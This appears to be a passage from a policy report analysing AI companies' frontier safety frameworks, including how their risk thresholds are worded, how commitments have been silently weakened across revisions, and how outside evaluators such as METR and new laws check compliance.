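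The word "known" excludes help with inventing a new pathogen, which OpenAI covers under its higher "Critical" threshold. But the 2021 baseline is a strength, because it stays fixed when competitors release new models. Google DeepMind compared some of its models with whatever was widely available, and Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Under both of those tests, a model looks less dangerous if competitors have already released something similar.

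OpenAI measures its models' abilities itself. Its staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that makes recommendations. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group, though a board committee may reverse that decision. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI considers it necessary and good testing is available.

Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the threshold, it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest score of any company for describing what such safeguards should achieve, including resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring of users. But OpenAI lists specific measures only as "potential safeguards", and it doesn't say what jailbreak success rate it would accept.

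OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It has to announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, but it decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. The conditions still make the exception narrower than the one in the Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored, under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in such a case.

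| Question | xAI's honesty limit, December 2025 | OpenAI's "High" biological threshold, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | A dishonesty rate of 50% or more on a public test | Meaningful help for novices, compared with 2021 tools |
| Who measures? | xAI, though outsiders can run the public examples | OpenAI, with outsiders at its discretion |
| What must happen? | The model fails the condition for deployment | OpenAI adds sufficient safeguards before release |
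| What excuses the company? | Nothing in the text | A conditional exception for rivals' conduct, and leadership's power to accept remaining risk |

xAI's limit is much more prescriptive than OpenAI's threshold, but OpenAI's is more demanding because it concerns an ability that could get many people killed, and a company that took it seriously would have to build expensive safeguards. An outsider who rewarded commitments just for including numbers would wrongly rate xAI's limit as the more demanding of the two.

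### What the EU Code adds

Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice provides a benchmark that neither company wrote alone. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each of the four risks they always have to assess. The tiers must be based on a model's capabilities but may also use other measures, such as its tendency to behave badly. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, justify that method and leave a safety margin. METR's *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), an example of a framework written to fit the Code, includes a method for determining when risks become unacceptable.

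By this standard, xAI's honesty limit was measurable but measured the wrong kind of thing. Honesty under pressure is an inclination, and the Code allows a company to add inclinations to a tier defined by capabilities, not to use them in its place. xAI also gave no justification for the level. Its 2026 framework follows the Code's language closely, with tiers and a margin, but outsiders can't check tiers that xAI hasn't printed. (The Code lets companies keep parts of their frameworks from the public, so the EU's AI Office may have seen more.)

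OpenAI's threshold describes a capability, and "Critical" is a tier above it. Whether the threshold is measurable depends on how OpenAI turns "meaningful" into a test result. It would plausibly count as measurable if OpenAI set the tests and the passing score before training a model, but not if OpenAI decided what the results meant after seeing them.

The Code demands less than SaferAI does. Signatories choose their own tiers, which can be measurable without being probabilities of harm, and they may express their risk estimates in words. A company could therefore satisfy Measure 4.1 and still score badly on SaferAI's criteria for risk tolerance, because neither the public nor a regulator would know what probability of disaster the company would accept.

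### Whether the science supports numbers

Companies reply that precise limits would be premature. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes a "flexible and durable" set of processes that can incorporate better tests as they mature, and Microsoft expects to revise the framework significantly. xAI's experience gives this argument some support. A company under pressure to produce a number may choose whatever is easy to measure, and the public may then mistake a precise limit for a safe one.

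A more basic problem is that these probabilities are hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because thousands have failed, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, and people who might attempt to cause one will adapt to the safeguards. An estimate of one in 100,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

But the reply treats two questions as one. How much risk a model poses is a scientific question, but how much risk is acceptable is a judgment about what the public should have to bear, and a company can state that limit even if it can't measure the risk. American nuclear regulators did roughly this in 1986, when they declared that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Because their risk estimates were very uncertain, they used the figure as a benchmark and didn't make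 it a licensing condition by itself, but critics could still hold them to it.

Companies have also written more numbers into their commitments than the reply implies. OpenAI defined one threshold for AI self-improvement as a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is hard to measure, but it's far more informative than "substantial acceleration". xAI dropped its numerical limits, but in the same framework it promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. If it can make those estimates, even roughly, it can say which ones would be too high.

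A less flattering explanation for vague wording is legal risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, so a lawyer would prefer promises that are hard to break. Even companies with no wish to endanger the public may therefore make weaker promises if the law enforces them, unless it also sets a minimum.

Scientific uncertainty is a good reason for a company not to know how much help a model can safely give a novice, but a poor reason for writing that the company "may" act once it has decided that the limit has been passed, or for letting executives who want to release a model overrule the people who tested it. A company that is unsure where to put a threshold can publish the tests it will use, set a provisional score before training starts, and give a date for reviewing that score.

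## How the text has changed since it was published

A company that sets its own threshold can also rewrite it, so a strict clause protects the public only as long as the company keeps it. An outsider can take four steps to find out whether the company has changed or dropped a commitment.

1. Save a dated copy of every version, together with whatever the company published about the revision.
2. Match each commitment in the old version with the passage on the same subject in the new one, and list those without a match.
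3. Mark each commitment as stronger, weaker or unchanged.
4. Record whether the company announced the change and gave a reason for it.

The saved copies matter because companies sometimes change a text without changing its version number. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that Meta had done this in March 2025. Meta's February framework covered models that matched or exceeded the frontier of the time, while the replacement covered only models that exceeded it.

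A company weakens a commitment by replacing "will" with "may", but not by rearranging a sentence. It also changes a commitment by altering what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, what the company discloses or what must follow a bad result.

When a commitment disappears from a company's policy, an outsider should check whether it has moved to another document before marking it as removed. Anthropic's policy used to describe its security audits in some detail, including tests by well-known independent experts. Version 3 left this description out, but Anthropic now states in a separate document, written to comply with the law, that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". It is fairest to record the commitment as "moved" and note that the new wording is much less specific but has some legal force. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier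 versions of the compliance document, so anybody without saved copies can't check how it has changed.

Two people should do the marking independently, because many of the decisions are close. For example, Version 3 dropped Anthropic's promise to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances. In the announcement, Anthropic said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" but didn't mention deletion. Zhu first counted this change as partly announced and later as announced. Both answers are defensible, and if only one person did the marking, nobody would know how many results depended on such choices.

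### The *Silent Revision* study

Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework files and nine related documents from the twelve companies in METR's survey. Five had issued only one numbered version. For the other seven, Zhu traced commitments through twelve revisions, which produced 710 entries. Zhu left out five revisions for which Anthropic had published marked-up copies, since those show every edit.

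A change counted as announced if someone reading only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It counted as partly announced if the account identified the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction of the change.

| Company | Revisions traced | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes not fully announced | Changes not mentioned at all |
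|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% | 27% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Leaving out xAI, which published no accounts of its revisions, companies did not fully announce 64% of their changes and did not mention 30% at all. Among existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved. (Zhu gives a total of 306 such changes, although the counts for the separate revisions add up to 307.)

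The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up only 48% of all changes. That would be too generous, since a new commitment may demand very little, but a reader who sees only the 75% might think the frameworks had shrunk. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and laxer in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

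Companies mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but were more likely to leave out the direction of the change for weakenings. They left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether, while the shares they did not fully announce were 70% and 52%. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It later removed the number and the dates, and its announcement described the company's thresholds as "sharpened".

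The figures on the direction of change are more reliable than those on disclosure. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed the doubtful entries. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the direction of change, both models scored 0.92 against Zhu's codes. On whether the company had announced the change, they scored about 0.6, below the 0.667 that the measure's inventor requires even for tentative conclusions. A second look at disputed entries cut the share of unmentioned changes from 53% to 30%, so that figure could easily change again.

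No other person coded the data independently of Zhu. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, which is a potential conflict of interest, although Anthropic had more recorded weakenings than any other company. Zhu also had no comparable figures for other industries' standards, so can't say whether 64% is unusually high. The figures don't show that companies meant to hide anything, because the people who write a changelog may describe the changes they care about and overlook the rest.

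Existing law doesn't solve the problem. California requires a large developer to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change, and the EU Code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can meet either requirement by describing the changes in general terms. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, which seems to require little work from a company that already knows what it changed.

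### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

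| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model before its security is ready | Anthropic pauses training | Anthropic delays in two situations that depend on its rivals | Weaker |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model can compress two years of AI progress into one | Weaker |
| Safety case at that threshold | Anthropic explains how it has made the risks acceptable | Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety | Weaker |
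| Protection against theft by states | A requirement once models dramatically speed up AI progress | A recommendation to the industry | Weaker |
| Existing safeguards against biological and chemical misuse | A requirement | Anthropic keeps them whatever its rivals do | Unchanged |
| Public reporting | Key materials on testing and release | An overall risk assessment every three to six months, including some internal models | Stronger |

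Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases: if it has a clear lead and can't yet show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or if all its relevant rivals have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, a situation that Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

The promise to pause had already weakened before Version 3. In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024 it allowed itself to use interim measures instead, and Zhu found no announcement of that change. Anthropic also widened the exception for rivals. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the exception originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad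 actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By 2025 the promise was conditional, though many people outside the company still thought it was binding.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite when it announced Version 3. First, its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer use them to argue that the risk was low, but stronger models had appeared before longer laboratory studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security. Anthropic added that it could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

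The policy also includes the argument that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

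Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), and many readers objected in the comments. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another argued that nobody has committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Others saw the change as breaking a promise on which people had based career decisions. One commenter defended Anthropic, saying that an entirely new kind of policy was always likely to change fundamentally, and asked exactly who had promised what. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

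Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. This is a good defence of telling the truth in 2026, but it doesn't excuse having let people believe otherwise earlier. It also doesn't settle whether Anthropic had to give up so much. They suggest it could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before releasing very capable models, neither of which depends on what rivals do.

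Later versions restored a little. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so, but this is a statement of intention and doesn't replace the old duty. Later in April, Anthropic made a firmer improvement by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it weakened a smaller commitment, promising fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

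### OpenAI's exception for rivals

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release. The clause weakened the framework, even with its conditions, but OpenAI listed it eleventh of twelve items in the changelog.

The same revision also weakened the text in less visible ways. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The new version has only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. Under a new footnote, models made by compressing or adapting a less dangerous one will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Zhu found neither change in the changelog. Someone who relied on the changelog would have known about the most controversial change but not about the loss of promised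 access, which outsiders may need to check everything else.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe how the company designs its protections and tests whether they work. OpenAI's leaders use the reports when deciding on releases, but the reports can't replace outside access, because the company's own staff produce and review them.

Three leading developers loosened the same kind of promise in less than a year through exceptions for rivals. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, OpenAI followed in April 2025, and Google DeepMind allowed comparisons with competitors to influence its release decisions that September. They may all have recognised the same problem, or each may have found it easier to loosen the promise once another had done so.

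In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal duties instead of revising its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which it said "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). An outsider should compare the rewrite that OpenAI was preparing in August with both documents, since a duty missing from one may still be in the other. If OpenAI dropped a duty in April 2025 and it reappeared in the legal framework, OpenAI was without it for thirteen months.

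### xAI's changes in 2025

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version in August. Between the two, Zhu counted 17 commitments that became weaker, 10 that became stronger and 7 that were new. One of the weakened commitments had promised that outsiders would test xAI's safeguards by attacking them, and the August text was less demanding about who would do the testing. xAI published no changelog or explanation. Two days later it replaced the file without a new version number, deleting "AISI", an abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from a list of organisations that had helped choose topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu treats that edit as immaterial because it altered no duty.

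Stelling and colleagues, who scored the frameworks in 2025, also examined changes between versions. They concluded that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened "without clear justification", and that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening when there is no changelog. In xAI's case, an outsider can show that the commitments that changed were weaker on balance in the August text, but can't say why.

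The comparison is also a little unfair to xAI, because the earlier text was a draft, and companies publish drafts partly to change them. The June 2026 revision is better evidence because it replaced one finished policy with another. In that revision, xAI weakened 24 commitments, strengthened 10 and dropped its numerical limits, again without explanation.

### Learning or retreat

A company may weaken its framework because it has learned that a rule didn't work, or because the rule had begun to get in its way. Timing is one sign of the reason. A change made just before the rule would take effect deserves more suspicion than one made years earlier.

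Anthropic's record contains several such cases. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month its next level of security first came into force, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that level had to stop. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that "confidently ruling out" its first threshold for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later Version 3 replaced the threshold with a higher one.

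The timing of a change is not enough to judge it by, because people also discover a rule's faults when they first try to follow it. Anthropic's explanation for the longer interval between tests, that rushing made them worse, is believable. Crossing the research threshold also would not have forced a pause by itself. Anthropic already had the required security and was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage, so it mainly needed a convincing argument that it had made the risks acceptable. Crossing the next threshold would have been much more expensive, because it required protection against theft by states.

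Later events count against the idea that Anthropic was simply moving thresholds out of reach. It redefined the research threshold again in July 2026, admitting that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", and in November it declared that it had met the new definition. It based that decision on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones, according to its filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A company trying to avoid the threshold could have waited for clearer evidence. The definition had also become more precise, with a worked example of what doubling the rate of progress means, as one would expect if Anthropic had been learning how to measure it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, made its threshold less precise by removing the "2x".

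A published reason is useful if it explains the particular change and the company then acts as though it believes it. Ambiguous tests explain why Anthropic rewrote its thresholds but not why it gave up the promise to pause, which competition does explain. If competition is the problem, as Williams and Freund argue, Anthropic should press harder for regulation that binds everybody. It has since done some of this. It proposed a law in June 2026, and its chief executive set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI also gave a reason for its exception, but xAI gave no reason for any of its changes.

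New duties can make up for lost ones, but only if they deal with the same danger. Anthropic's risk reports tell people more than its old policy did, and one of its new safety goals has already produced a result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons safeguards, which it completed in October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, however, and it describes such goals as "not hard commitments". A report that a model is too dangerous also protects people less than a duty not to release it. (Losing the duty doesn't mean that Anthropic will never pause. It stopped the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.)

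On this evidence, Anthropic learned something about thresholds but retreated from its commitment to pause. It changed its mind about pausing mostly because of how governments and competitors behaved. It still recommends to the whole industry many of the safeguards it no longer promises to adopt alone, so it evidently still thinks they are needed. This doesn't establish capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because Anthropic argues that the public would be less safe if it stopped alone, and nothing in the published record shows that it believed otherwise.

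## Who checks compliance and what follows a breach

A company can leave a strict promise in its framework for years while ignoring it, and comparing versions of the framework won't reveal this. Someone has to check what the company does. An outsider can ask four questions to judge how much to trust what the checker finds.

1. Who picks the verifier, and who pays?
2. What may the verifier see?
3. Who controls what the public reads?
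4. What does a breach cost?

A bad answer to one question can undo good answers to the others. An independent inspector who sees only the payroll will miss the sacking of a union organiser, and an inspector who sees everything but isn't allowed to publish is little help to anyone outside the company. Factories have had inspectors like these for decades, so the record of factory inspections is the best guide to what goes wrong.

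### What factory auditors found and missed

Anner (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*, coded all 805 factory audits that the Fair Labor Association carried out between 2002 and 2010. The audits were formally independent of the factories, because the association paid the auditing firms itself and drew a random sample of about 120 factories a year. But companies supplied well over half of the association's budget. Trade unions had left the talks that led to its creation after companies rejected their demands for a living wage and for monitoring free of corporate influence.

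The auditors recorded 14,401 violations. About 40 per cent concerned health and safety, and another 31 per cent concerned pay, benefits and working hours. Only 5 per cent concerned freedom of association, which is the right to form a union, bargain collectively and strike.

Other evidence makes it hard to believe that the factories treated unions well. The auditors found no violation of freedom of association in Guatemala in the whole period, although independent experts ranked the country among the worst in the world for labour rights. In 2004 the auditors found no case anywhere of employers blacklisting union members, while the US State Department found strong evidence of it in Central American clothing zones. When the association investigated nineteen complaints from outsiders, 32 per cent of the violations concerned freedom of association. Workers' representatives probably chose to complain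 about the rights they cared about most, so the true share may lie between the audit figure and the complaints figure.

Anner argues that schemes under corporate influence look hardest for abuses that would embarrass a brand, such as child labour, and less hard for violations of rights that would weaken managers' control. A company that finds a scheme too rigorous can move to another, and the scheme's staff know this. Another possible explanation is that some violations are harder to detect. A payroll shows whether a factory pays overtime, but not whether a supervisor threatened an organiser. Human Rights Watch describes a later analysis of 21,041 audit reports from several industries, which also contained few findings on freedom of association, forced labour or harassment. The analysis suggested that audits lasting a few days were too short to detect these abuses. One auditing expert told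 Human Rights Watch that the quality of an audit depends on its price.

Correction rates give Anner's explanation some extra support, because the difficulty of finding a violation no longer matters once an auditor has found it. Between 2007 and 2010 the association reported correcting 38.5 per cent of violations of freedom of association, compared with an average of 72 per cent for everything else and 85.5 per cent for child labour. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights*, Anner's own summary, explains that the 38.5 per cent includes partial corrections. Part of the gap may also arise because hostility to unions is harder to correct than a blocked fire exit.

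AI evaluators are similarly tempted to check what is easy to count, such as benchmark scores. It is harder to check whether an executive overruled the safety team or whether staff felt able to object to a release. As with freedom of association in sustainability audits, the evidence is rarely in the records, and the company may dislike the findings.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

The certified garment factory that caught fire in MSI Integrity's account was Ali Enterprises in Karachi. It had obtained its certificate in August 2012 under SA8000, a workplace standard that covers health and safety, and the fire broke out on 11 September. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of the victims. An inspector could have found these defects by trying the doors. (A Pakistani court convicted two men of arson in 2020, which explains how the fire began but not why so many people could not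 get out.)

Social Accountability International, the American nonprofit that owns the standard, did not inspect factories itself. Each factory hired and paid a certification firm. In this case the firm was RINA of Italy, which relied on a Pakistani subcontractor. Foreign buyers who trusted the certificate were therefore relying on inspectors they had not chosen and had probably never heard of. *Responsibility Outsourced* (2013), a report by the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, used the factory as a case study. It was published the day before Rana Plaza collapsed.

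KiK, a German discount chain and the factory's main customer, eventually agreed to pay more than $5 million to survivors and bereaved families. RINA denied responsibility, and mediation in Italy ended in 2020 without the firm agreeing to pay. A certifier that loses little by being wrong has less reason to be careful, especially if a strict inspection might send the customer to a competitor. The same would be true of an AI auditor that developers could hire and replace at will. Three developers are planning a standards body that would certify such auditors, but developers would still be the ones paying them.

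### What sixteen companies could show the public

Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen signatories, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company received a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, then settled the rest with their colleagues. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

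OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues give the average as 54 per cent in the published summary and 53.3 per cent in the results.

The worst result was on the security of model weights, where the sixteen companies averaged 17 per cent. The average was this low mostly because eleven companies published nothing relevant and scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54 per cent, much the same as the average for the whole test. This fits the individual scores, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Google and Amazon would each have met one. (The results section also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but that would require the five companies to average 73 per cent, more than any of them scored.)

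A company's silence about its practices is weak evidence of bad conduct. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, and a developer with excellent security has a good reason not to describe it. Some of the eleven companies hardly develop models, and Meta released the weights of its best-known models, although the promise to protect weights still applied to any it had not released. Wang and colleagues reply that each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

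High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies scored 100 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

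The study therefore measures how much evidence of its compliance a company has made public. This is useful because legislators who rely on a commitment should know whether there is any evidence that the company kept it. But a company can raise its score by publishing a better description of what it already does, and no one in the study inspected the companies to check whether their descriptions matched their practice.

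### METR inside Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with inside access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

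METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of the company's models. It could afford this because, according to METR, funders had committed about $71 million to it in six months. This payment arrangement is much better than the one at Ali Enterprises, but Anthropic still decided whether to give METR access.

Anthropic also decided what METR could see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result, but a verifier with a right to the data could have finished the check.

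METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A composite of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase.

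An outsider can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR writes that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It was also allowed to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers know roughly where evidence is missing.

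Anthropic says it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were also commercially sensitive. Both reasons are believable, and either could have led to the same redactions, so the public can't tell how much each mattered. Someone with no stake in the competition between developers could read the full text and judge whether the redactions were necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

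The value of private access is clearest in METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was a doubling of the pace of progress. In the public version of the report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version, as Brinsa recounts, gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

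The public sentence was defensible, since the central estimate was below two, but it left out the doubt that readers most needed to know about. No outsider could have noticed the omission without seeing both versions.

METR had already shown that it would criticize its host, Anthropic. METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence that had appeared since the report.

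External reviewers have been given access on varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But an unused veto can still make a reviewer more cautious, and readers would not know about a review that a company had vetoed.

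In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to that of its own employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can still require some redactions. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says the company cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. That is a real improvement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions the outside auditors or evaluators that companies promised under the 2026 White House accord.

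In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and the rules for accountants would probably disqualify those staff from auditing their friends. During the 2026 assessment, Anthropic offered one team member a job, which the member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. SE Gyges's more serious objection is that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The abandoned check on computing power supports this, as does METR's admission that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. However, the public learned things from METR's reviews that were not in Anthropic's report, which is evidence against the stronger claim that METR is no check at all.

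There may also be little to audit yet. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies seldom make standardised safety claims that somebody could verify or disprove. Unlike a factory inspector checking whether a door opens, METR has to interpret ambiguous measurements, and other experts can't judge how well it did so if they can't see the measurements. METR also wrote that the practices used in an earlier Anthropic review would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

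### Missed dates and disputed promises

The first difficulty is often agreeing that a breach happened. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published a safety report about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had earlier described the March release as experimental. It replied to the accusation that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The voluntary commitments included transparency but set no deadline for such a report, so Google could deny a breach even though people had used the model for weeks without one.

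xAI's case is much clearer because it involved a date. Its draft framework of February 2025 promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May without any acknowledgement from the company, and the revised framework appeared in August. xAI was open to criticism, but no institution could impose a penalty.

By February 2026, California could take legal action against an AI company for breaking its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken state law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI was treating the model as having "High" cyber capability, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods,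 and that it was confident it had complied. The state's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The company may always have intended this reading. But it wrote the rule, tested the model and then explained what the rule meant. A court or regulator is useful even if it agrees with the company, because someone other than the company decides.

### What the laws add

Three laws now affect these promises. Each requires companies to follow their own frameworks in some respects, and also imposes duties that a company can't remove by editing its framework.

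| Law | Tied to the company's own framework | Outside minimum | Maximum fine | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it | A report when a new model is released, incident reports, no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
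| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it | Incident reports within 72 hours, disclosures to a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Signatories of the Code of Practice follow the frameworks they write under it | Testing, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, cybersecurity, reports of serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

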